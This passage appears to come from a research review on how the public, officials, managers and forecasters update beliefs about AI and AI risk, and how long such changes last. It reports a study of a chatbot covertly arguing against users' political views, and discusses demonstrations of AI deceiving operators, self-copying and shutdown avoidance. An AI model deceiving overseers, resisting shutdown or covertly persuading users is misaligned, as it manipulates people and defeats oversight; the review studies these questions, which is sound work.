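What people learn from watching AI also depends on how they generalize. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Its success on a problem had no clear relation to how hard people found it.

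Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed, although its performance didn't follow that pattern. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's chance by 3.2 points, about half as much.

The same assumption distorts what people learn from a single result. Participants lowered their estimates of ChatGPT's overall ability more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This is sound reasoning about students. If a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and a weak one fails 20%, seeing a student fail an easy problem should multiply the odds that the student is weak by 10 (20/2). If their failure rates on hard problems are 50% and 80%, seeing a student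 fail a hard problem should multiply the odds by only 1.6. But ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to how hard people find the problems, so failing an easy problem revealed no more about its overall ability than failing a hard one.

Experience did not fully correct the error. In a second experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. The table shows the success rates.

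| Problems | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best strategy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which had an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The human-like presentation apparently encouraged people to think that an AI that was better than people at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

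Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were stranger. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one (a human-like mistake) or advice on baby food (a stranger one). Of the parents who saw the more human-like mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. More of them also used the chatbot later, but the numbers were small: 3.3% (about 15 people) against 1.3% (about 6).

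ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models can do school mathematics easily, but people can make the same mistake in reasoning about any model. ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". People who saw only the exam result might overestimate what AI could do in an office, while people who saw only the miscount might dismiss warnings about its abilities. An experiment that shows participants only one impressive result or one silly mistake is therefore likely to skew their judgments in that direction.

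### Machine, tool or companion

Introductory videos can change which mental capacities people think AI has. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One explained how language models predict the next word, another showed what they are useful for, and the third presented them as companions that could connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

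Only the companion video raised these ratings. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities 5.0 on average, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and emotional capacities 2.2, compared with 1.6. Ratings for bodily capacities such as tiredness barely differed. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

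The study of anthropomorphic reading packets found no such influence on attitudes to AI, but it varied only the packets' wording, whereas the companion video made a claim about what language models are like. People who accept that claim may also be quicker to believe that AI could form its own goals, although the experiment did not measure this.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and got the same result. This time, some people rated the capacities after answering eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. In the companion and tool groups, those who had already used Theta's answers gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities. This evidence is weak because the four groups combined showed no clear difference.

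It's also unclear what participants learned from Theta, because the researchers had made half of its answers wrong and half of them self-contradictory. In the British experiment, the researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT could do well, and most users found it helpful. Those two sessions could push opinions in opposite directions even if everyone reasoned in the same way, so researchers can't measure the effect of using AI once and apply the result everywhere.

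### What a demonstration leaves open

Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe hope that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system deceiving its operators in a test, will convince doubters. One objection is that a demonstration persuades people only of what it shows. Some doubters think AI will never be capable enough to take over, others think a superintelligent system would be kind, and others trust people to notice the danger and stop it. Seeing a system deceive its operators might trouble those who expect AI to be kind, but it gives those who trust people to stop it little reason to change their minds.

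Bayes' rule makes the objection more precise. Evidence should raise a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe only if they think the evidence is more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. An engineer who knows how researchers trained and instructed the system may have thought it equally likely to deceive them in either world, especially if they told it to pursue a harmful goal. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the engineer's estimate should stay the same.

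Defenders of demonstrations reply that a demonstration doesn't need to convince everyone. It is useful if it refutes something many people believe, and presenters can make this clear by quoting predictions that turned out to be wrong. An engineer who learned nothing from it may still be mistaken about how companies and governments will behave, but correcting that mistake requires a different argument. Defenders also say that people can follow an explanation without taking it seriously, just as someone who understands the chemistry of gunpowder might still laugh at a pistol until they see it fired.

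The engineer may also be wrong about having expected the result, since almost any behavior can seem obvious afterward. Experimenters can check by asking participants beforehand to predict what the system will do. If only the people who had called deception unlikely raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the demonstration probably worked by giving them new information. If people who had expected deception raise theirs just as much, fear is a more likely explanation.

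## How policymakers, managers and experts update

Legislators, managers and AI researchers have more power to act on a changed belief than most survey participants do. They also differ from the public, and from each other, in what they already know, so a message that changes the public's beliefs may have no effect on them, or a very different one.

### Officials

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports a field experiment in which they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story and emails that gave expert information both drew more clicks than more general emails, with no clear difference between the two.

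A click shows that a message got someone's attention, which is useful to know because most information-provision experiments guarantee attention. But clicks are a poor measure of belief. A legislator may open a link about AI because they already worry about it, or because they disagree and want to see the argument. In many offices, an assistant reads the email. Measuring whether beliefs changed would have required questioning the legislators afterward, and legislators seldom answer surveys.

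Experiments on what officials believe about AI risk are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from other areas of policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities to measure how much local policymakers would pay to learn research findings. In a second experiment, they told mayors how well tax reminder letters work, gave them templates for the letters and checked whether the mayors used them. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) point out that officials can want research and act on it but still misread it.

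Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants imagined a program to raise school enrollment above its current 90% and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and gave their probabilities again. One of the two results was 2 percentage points better or worse than they had expected on average.

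Before seeing the results, officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about such programs. Under the updating formula, their greater certainty should have led them to revise their estimates less, but they gave the new results more weight than the researchers did. Officials may therefore be easier to persuade than experts, even when they sound more certain.

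Participants also learned more from good news than from bad. Among people with learning rates between −0.5 and 1.5, the average rate was 0.17 higher for good results. With only rates between 0 and 1 included, the difference falls to 0.08, which could be chance. There is weaker evidence that participants paid too little attention to how precise the studies were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points, while a Bayesian with the same prior would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would also be too narrow, at 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

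These biases did not differ significantly among officials, aid staff and researchers, but the study included so few officials that it could have missed a large difference. The margin of error on the difference in good-news bias between officials and a comparison group of online workers was about 0.3, which is larger than the bias itself.

It is also unclear what would count as good news about AI. An official who runs a testing program for AI systems might give too much weight to a study showing that the tests work, and one whose job is to attract AI companies might do the same with a study showing that the systems are safe.

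Officials' decisions may respond to uncertainty better than their stated beliefs do. In another part of the survey, participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. People who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Participants also took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, a change that would be easy to make in a briefing on AI tests.

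### Managers

Managers often decide whether their teams use AI, whatever senior executives want. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, conducted in November 2025. Each manager watched one of three videos, which had the same narrator and lasted about two minutes. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and the third, a control, gave facts about the main AI companies.

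The table shows the effects of the displacement video compared with the control video.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Plans to adopt or expand AI | −0.40 |
| Willingness to argue for AI at work | −0.44 |
| Plans to increase staff | About −0.2 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring | About 0 |

The productivity video had no significant average effect on any of these outcomes, and the data rule out effects larger than 0.2.

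Prior knowledge could explain the contrast. Nearly three-quarters of the managers reported that their teams used AI at least a few times a week, and over 70% viewed it positively, so the productivity video gave them little new information. Only 13% expected AI mainly to displace workers, and the displacement video contradicted what most of the others believed. Consistent with this explanation, the productivity video made managers whose teams rarely used AI about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to argue for it.

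But the limits of the answer scale would produce the same pattern. In the control group, more than 83% of managers already thought they were unlikely to halt the adoption of AI. Someone who has chosen the most favorable answer can't choose a better one, while managers in teams that rarely use AI can still move up the scale. Asking managers to forecast how many hours AI would save their team would help separate the two explanations, because that answer has no obvious upper limit.

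The fall in staffing plans is harder to explain. A manager who starts to see AI as a substitute for workers should want more AI and fewer staff, but these managers wanted less of both. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video made managers feel more uncertain in general. If so, a grim video about trade or energy prices might also have lowered hiring plans. The experiment can't rule this out because its control video was neutral.

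A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain all of this. The effects on AI plans were about three times as large as the gap that explicit hints produced in the economics tasks de Quidt and colleagues studied. Also, a manager trying to look considerate after a video about lost jobs would more likely promise to hire people than to cut back.

Merritt and colleagues estimate that lower perceived benefits account for about 40% of the fall in willingness to argue for AI, and that higher perceived risks account for another 42%. This breakdown is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the beliefs. For example, the video could have put a manager in a bad mood and made all of their answers more negative.

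Unlike the British and American managers, the German tax advisers became more likely to plan to use AI after receiving news about automation. They saw official figures about tasks, which an employer short of staff could read as good news, while the managers heard about jobs disappearing. Merritt and colleagues measured only intentions, minutes after the video, so their study can't show whether the managers later bought less software.

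### Months of argument

New information is least likely to surprise AI experts and professional forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

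Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could prove them wrong. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would sincerely make the same forecasts.

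The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned expert spent 31.

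| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

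*"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a near-total, lasting collapse of population or the economy, so it left out some futures in which people survive but lose control.*

In percentage points, the concerned group closed a fifth of the gap and the skeptics closed almost none of it. On the log-odds scale, the concerned group closed 5% of the gap and the skeptics 3%, so the two groups moved about equally little.

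Even these small shifts may have had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side also had 11 people, so its median is one person's answer. The institute had picked participants because they disagreed strongly, which probably left out the people who were easiest to persuade.

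The skeptics and the concerned participants could each summarize the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. Most of the disagreement seems to come from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

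Arguments between scholars in other fields often end similarly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked skeptics and people concerned about AI risk to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted to see real demonstrations of dangers that had so far been theoretical to them. The concerned group would be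 somewhat reassured if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

Yet the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 points to 21.5. Their report illustrates why with a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some alarming event by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is:

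0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1%

Bayes' rule requires the average of a person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, to equal their current estimate, because anyone who expects to become more worried should be more worried now. A skeptic can therefore be open to evidence and still expect most of the next few years' news to be mildly reassuring. Even the alarming event would leave this skeptic's estimate far below the concerned group's.

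The two sides also cared about different evidence. The questions whose answers would most change the skeptics' views tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. For the concerned group, they were more often about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI's economic effects over the next few years and its progress on many capabilities did not seem likely to change either side's views much. So an experiment that gave experts a forecast of job losses would be a poor test of whether they can change their minds about catastrophe.

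One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. The researchers think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information, but deference to friends would produce the same data.

### Unfamiliar or unpersuaded

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and suggests that some skeptical experts don't know the arguments. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

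Experts who knew more were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship program on AI safety, and they alone would produce much of this pattern. Some of the correlations are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

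Field's reading experiment was too small to show whether teaching experts the arguments changes their views. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each of four texts. Comparing final answers between two groups of that size gives a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one the displacement video had on managers. Field interprets the small changes as a sign of settled worldviews, but the data can't establish that.

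The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration are a better test of the idea because they spent weeks studying the case for concern and learned to summarize it. Their estimates of the risk stayed near 0.1%. But most of them were forecasters, and an engineer who had never thought about the subject might respond differently.

### Stubborn or already informed

A small update is reasonable if someone has already heard the evidence. Vivalt and Coville found that people who knew the research on a program updated less when they saw new results, and at the Harvard talk the few self-described experts were the least likely to raise their estimates. The forecasters had also had years to consider the case for AI risk. If they had already taken it into account, another month of argument gave them little reason to change their forecasts.

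That explains why people didn't change their minds, but it doesn't justify how confident they were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

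So the superforecasters' views on AI progress were firm but not well informed. However, the four measures are related and may count as a single surprise, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. The most accurate participants were also no more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so the results don't show which side was right about catastrophe.

A better test of stubbornness is whether forecasters changed their predictions once the evidence came in. The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with answers to the same question about nine months earlier. Participants predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at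 level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Group | Average forecast, summer 2025 | Average forecast, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their views the most. Months of argument had barely changed superforecasters' views in 2022 and 2023, but nine months of events did. The skeptics in the collaboration had predicted that events would change their own views. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

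The public's views changed least, although the public presumably had the most to learn. Everyone in an experiment sees the same message, but between surveys people learn only what they come across, and experts follow AI closely. Someone who keeps up with the news can therefore seem unresponsive in an experiment but responsive over a year.

The panel has no control group, so nobody can say which events caused the change. Responses also varied, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by that much. People who forecast a greater impact are not necessarily more afraid of AI. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

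Forecasters may still have been updating too slowly. The panel also predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already passed the public's end-of-year forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left.

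## How long belief changes last

Almost every experiment on AI has measured beliefs within minutes of a message. If the change disappears by the following week, it can hardly affect how someone votes or what a company does next year. To find out how much survives, researchers run a follow-up wave and calculate:

persistence = effect at the follow-up / immediate effect

Haaland and colleagues report that the learning rate in Roth and Wohlfart's recession experiment was 0.32 at first and 0.13 two weeks later. Persistence was therefore 41% (0.13/0.32).

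Studies wait for different lengths of time, so it helps to convert persistence into a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half:

half-life = time to follow-up × ln 2 / −ln(persistence)

The half-life for the recession forecasts is 2 × 0.693 / 0.901, or about 1.5 weeks. In an experiment on house prices, the learning rate fell from 0.18 to 0.13 over two months, which implies a half-life of a little over four months.

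The formula assumes that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every week, which a single follow-up can't test. An effect might lose half its size overnight and then barely change for a year. Half-lives are useful for comparing studies but unreliable for estimating the effect after the last survey.

### Inflation beliefs months later

Cavallo and co-authors found learning rates between 0.3 and 0.8 for information about inflation and prices, and about half of the effect remained two months later. Few researchers wait much longer to follow up, because they lose more participants every month. Haaland and colleagues found one exception, a study that followed up after a year.

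The 2018 experiment on American households had follow-ups after three and six months. The table shows how much each message changed inflation expectations relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Message | Immediately | After 3 months | After 6 months | Persistence at 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inflation | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 | 3% |
| Federal Reserve's target | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 | 33% |
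| Federal Reserve's forecast | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 | 22% |
| Federal Reserve's full statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 9% |
| *USA Today* article | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 | 27% |
| Unemployment rate | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 89% |
| Gasoline prices | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 | None |

The margin of error on each follow-up figure is just under 0.2 points, so persistence is very uncertain for messages that had little initial effect. For the unemployment rate message, the share of the effect that remained could be anywhere from about a third to more than 100%. The estimates for the target and forecast messages are more precise, and suggest that about a quarter of the effect remained after three months, a half-life of about a month and a half.

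At that rate, about 6% of the effect, or 0.06 points, would remain after six months, far too little for this experiment to detect. Only the six-month result for recent inflation is distinguishable from zero, and it has the wrong sign. The researchers attribute it to chance.

The Bank of Italy's survey gives the same firms information every quarter, so it shows that repeated messages can affect decisions, but not how quickly the effect of a single message fades. *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions* matches the survey to credit records. Firms whose inflation expectations were higher because of the information did not borrow more overall, but they switched from long-term loans to short-term ones with higher interest rates.

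In a simple calculation, repeating a message keeps its effect from dying out but raises the effect by less than half. Suppose each quarterly message closes 40% of the remaining gap between a manager's belief and the signal, and half of the total change disappears before the next message. The first message closes 40% of the original gap, which falls to 20% by the time the second arrives. The second brings the total to 52%. After several more, the total settles at 57% just after each message and 29% just before the next. The calculation assumes that managers give the tenth message as much weight as the first, which is generous.

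The Italian survey could also directly measure how belief changes fade. When the bank reshuffles its groups, some firms stop receiving the information, and researchers could compare them with firms that had not been receiving it before.

### Why effects fade

An effect can fade because people forget the information, because newer information replaces it, or because people's initial answers never reflected learning. The right response depends on the cause. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten a figure, but not someone who has since read a better one.

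Each group's average answer helps to distinguish forgetting from replacement. Suppose everyone initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and an expert forecast lowers the treated group's average to 14%. The table shows two possible follow-up results.

| | Treated group | Control group | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the forecast | 14% | 20% | 6 points |
| Follow-up, if people forgot | 19% | 20% | 1 point |
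| Follow-up, if both groups read the same news | 12% | 13% | 1 point |

Persistence is 17% in both cases. But in the second case the treated group forgot nothing. The control group caught up.

Asking people to recall the information tests forgetting more directly. In the 2018 experiment, some participants read the Federal Reserve's inflation target. Three months later, their estimates of the target had fallen by only 0.34 points more than the control group's. By six months the difference was 0.12 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the effects faded because people forgot what they had read.

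Forgetting doesn't explain everything, though. Six months after being told the recent inflation rate, people still gave estimates of past inflation that were 0.21 points lower, but their expectations of future inflation were no longer lower. Perhaps they partly remembered the figure but no longer thought it relevant, since a figure for last year's inflation goes out of date within months. A 2% target stays current for longer, which would fit the table, where telling people the target had a longer-lasting effect than telling them recent inflation.

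The message about gasoline prices is the most likely case of replacement. It had the largest immediate effect, but that effect was gone after three months. Drivers see new prices at the pump every week, so they had no reason to keep relying on an old one. However, the message may also have worked at first by reminding people of an annoying expense, which would be priming rather than learning.

To test whether people were anchoring on a number rather than learning from it, the researchers told one group that the US population had grown by 2% over three years. This fact is almost irrelevant to inflation, but it lowered inflation expectations by 0.22 points. Anchoring could therefore account for about a fifth of the immediate effect of the Federal Reserve's figures. After three months, the population figure had no detectable effect.

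A follow-up after a few days would separate these causes better than one after three months. By the earlier date, anchors and moods should have faded, but most people would still remember the message and little news would have replaced it. Measuring persistence from that point instead of from the first few minutes would give a fairer estimate of how long learning lasts.

### Surveys teach the people who answer them

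Participants who struggle to answer a question about inflation may look up the figure afterward or notice it when it is next in the news. Kim and Binder measured this in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, using a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that questions the same people up to 12 times and gives them no information about inflation.

By the second interview, people's inflation forecasts had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since the first. By the twelfth, they had fallen by 2.6 points, and people's uncertainty had shrunk by about a third. The forecasts also became more accurate, since most people start out expecting too much inflation. These changes are larger than the immediate effects of most messages in the 2018 experiment, although nobody gave these people any information.

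People who were least certain at the start changed their beliefs most, as Bayes' rule predicts. Expectations about participants' own earnings changed much less, presumably because people already follow their own pay closely.

The time between surveys also matters. The University of Michigan interviews people twice, six months apart, and their inflation expectations fall by only 0.3 points on average. In 2021, when inflation was rising sharply, repeat participants expected more inflation than new ones, which suggests they had been following the news.

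Kim and Binder also consider that practice may make people better at expressing beliefs they already held. Later answers would then be closer to what the public really thinks. But practice alone doesn't easily explain why the difference between new and repeat participants changes with economic events. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, new participants expected inflation of 11.5% on average, and repeat participants expected 2.4%. Kim and Binder think learning is the more likely explanation but can't rule out practice.

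In a randomized experiment, both groups take the same surveys, so learning prompted by the surveys doesn't create a false effect, but it can hide a lasting one. If the first survey prompts people in the control group to look up what AI experts think, their beliefs will move toward those of the treated group, and the message will seem to wear off because the control group has found the same information.

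Kim and Binder suggest leaving longer gaps between surveys or recruiting more new participants for each wave. In an experiment on AI, researchers could add people to the follow-up who had never taken the first survey. If their answers differed from the control group's, the control group had probably learned something from taking the first survey.

### Who comes back

A third of the participants in the 2018 experiment did not complete the three-month follow-up. If the people who returned were more attentive than those who dropped out, they may have learned more initially. Dividing their follow-up effect by everyone's immediate effect would then overstate persistence. Calculating both effects for the same people avoids this problem. When the researchers used only people who had answered every wave, the results were nearly identical.

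Dropout is a worse problem when the message itself affects who returns for the follow-up survey. Suppose a warning about AI has no lasting effect, and at the follow-up half of each group would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other half at 15%, so the true average in both groups is 10%. If the warning annoyed the people at 5% so much that 30% of them refuse the second survey, the treated group's measured average will be 10.9%. If the immediate effect was 3 percentage points, about 30% of it will appear to have lasted when none of it did.

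Comparing dropout rates between groups is a useful check, but the rates can be equal even if different kinds of people left each group. Researchers can also check whether their results hold when they fill in the missing answers under different assumptions. In the three-wave experiment on workers with algorithmic bosses, the researchers first assumed that everyone missing from the last survey had gone back to their original views, and then that they had kept the views they reported right after the task. The main results held under both assumptions.

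Follow-ups need larger samples when effects fade, even if nobody drops out. Haaland and colleagues recommend about 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or 1,000 if 30% will drop out. If half of that effect fades before the follow-up, detecting the rest takes four times as many people, or about 4,000 per group at the start with the same dropout.

### What AI experiments have measured so far

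The worker experiment is one of the few AI studies with a follow-up measurement. The effect of reading positive comments about AI was still present four to seven days later, but that is too soon to tell whether it would have lasted a month.

A Japanese trial should provide a longer test. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026) is a registered experiment within a national online panel, with about 9,000 participants. Fieldwork is planned for late August to the end of November 2026. Everyone will estimate how many of every 100 workers in Japan have jobs with high exposure to AI. A random half will then see a published estimate from an international organization. All participants will answer questions about redistribution and AI policy, and then about AI exposure again.

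The next wave, in early 2027, will repeat the questions without the information, about four months after respondents received it. Inflation research gives only a loose prediction of how much of the change in belief will remain by then. The estimate is 16% using the half-life of a month and a half from the 2018 experiment, and about half using the half-life from the house price experiment.

Okubo and Wagner also ask how many of every 100 workers are foreign. If people who saw the AI figure also change their answers to this question, the number itself probably acted as an anchor.

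The trial is better suited to measuring beliefs than policy preferences. The follow-up is expected to include about 6,300 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.071 standard deviations. If the information raised support for redistribution by 0.1 standard deviations and half of that remained, there would be only about a 50% chance of detecting the remaining effect. The Japanese government also complicated one of the two main policy questions, which mentions consumption tax cuts, by announcing a temporary cut in the consumption tax on food in July 2026, before the trial began.

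### Conversations that last and hints that don't

Some persuasion studies have found effects that last longer than the effects of giving people inflation figures. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The model responded to each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants also became less likely to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

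One reason for the difference may be that participants learned why a claim was wrong, and reasons may be easier to remember than a percentage. Another may be that the evidence about an old conspiracy theory rarely changes, so nothing in those two months replaced what they had learned. An argument about AI risk also gives people reasons to remember, but the evidence about AI risk changes more often.

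Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change opinions gradually and covertly. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot used by one group argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

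The covert arguments changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the change was 1 percentage point for the covert arguments, which could easily be chance, and 21 points for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that people saw little of the covert arguments. Only 60% of the group had any conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it came up, the chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change by a larger amount.

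The comparison between 1 and 21 points also doesn't separate initial persuasion from later decay. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after the conversation, while many of the covert messages were days or weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the last 24 hours and 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. This looks like decay, but Velez and colleagues caution that people's own behavior determined who was in these groups.

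Nobody measured the open conversation's effect again. The closest evidence is a side test in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favorable or balanced. The favorable version changed attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is 60% of the effect, which implies a half-life of about four weeks, though the margin of error allows for anything between 14% and 100% remaining. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.09 standard deviations after eight weeks, a quarter of its original size but still nearly three times the covert effect.

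Judging from these results, a long conversation about AI risk would probably change people's views more than scattered remarks would, and a figure read once would probably lose much of its effect within a few months. But they don't show how long a change in someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would last. People who forget an inflation forecast still see prices every week, which pulls their expectations back toward the usual level. Nothing in daily life does this to beliefs about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A new belief might therefore last longer, or people might forget it sooner because they never use it.

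News quickly replaces beliefs about what AI can do. In spring 2026, AI nearly reached the level on software tasks that experts had forecast for the end of the year, while the survey collecting those forecasts was still open. If an experiment had given people that forecast and questioned them again in the autumn, the participants who still believed it would have been those who had not kept up with the news.

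## Applying the inflation design to AI risk

The closest economic model for an experiment on AI risk is a study of recession expectations, because a recession, like a catastrophe, is a bad event whose probability people can estimate. In *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, Roth and Wohlfart (2019) surveyed 1,124 Americans in full-time work in the summer of 2017 and asked them the chance that US output would fall in the last quarter of the year. Each participant then saw one of two real forecasts from a regular survey of professional forecasters, which put the chance at either 5% or 35%. When participants answered again about ten minutes later, the two groups' averages differed by 10 percentage points.

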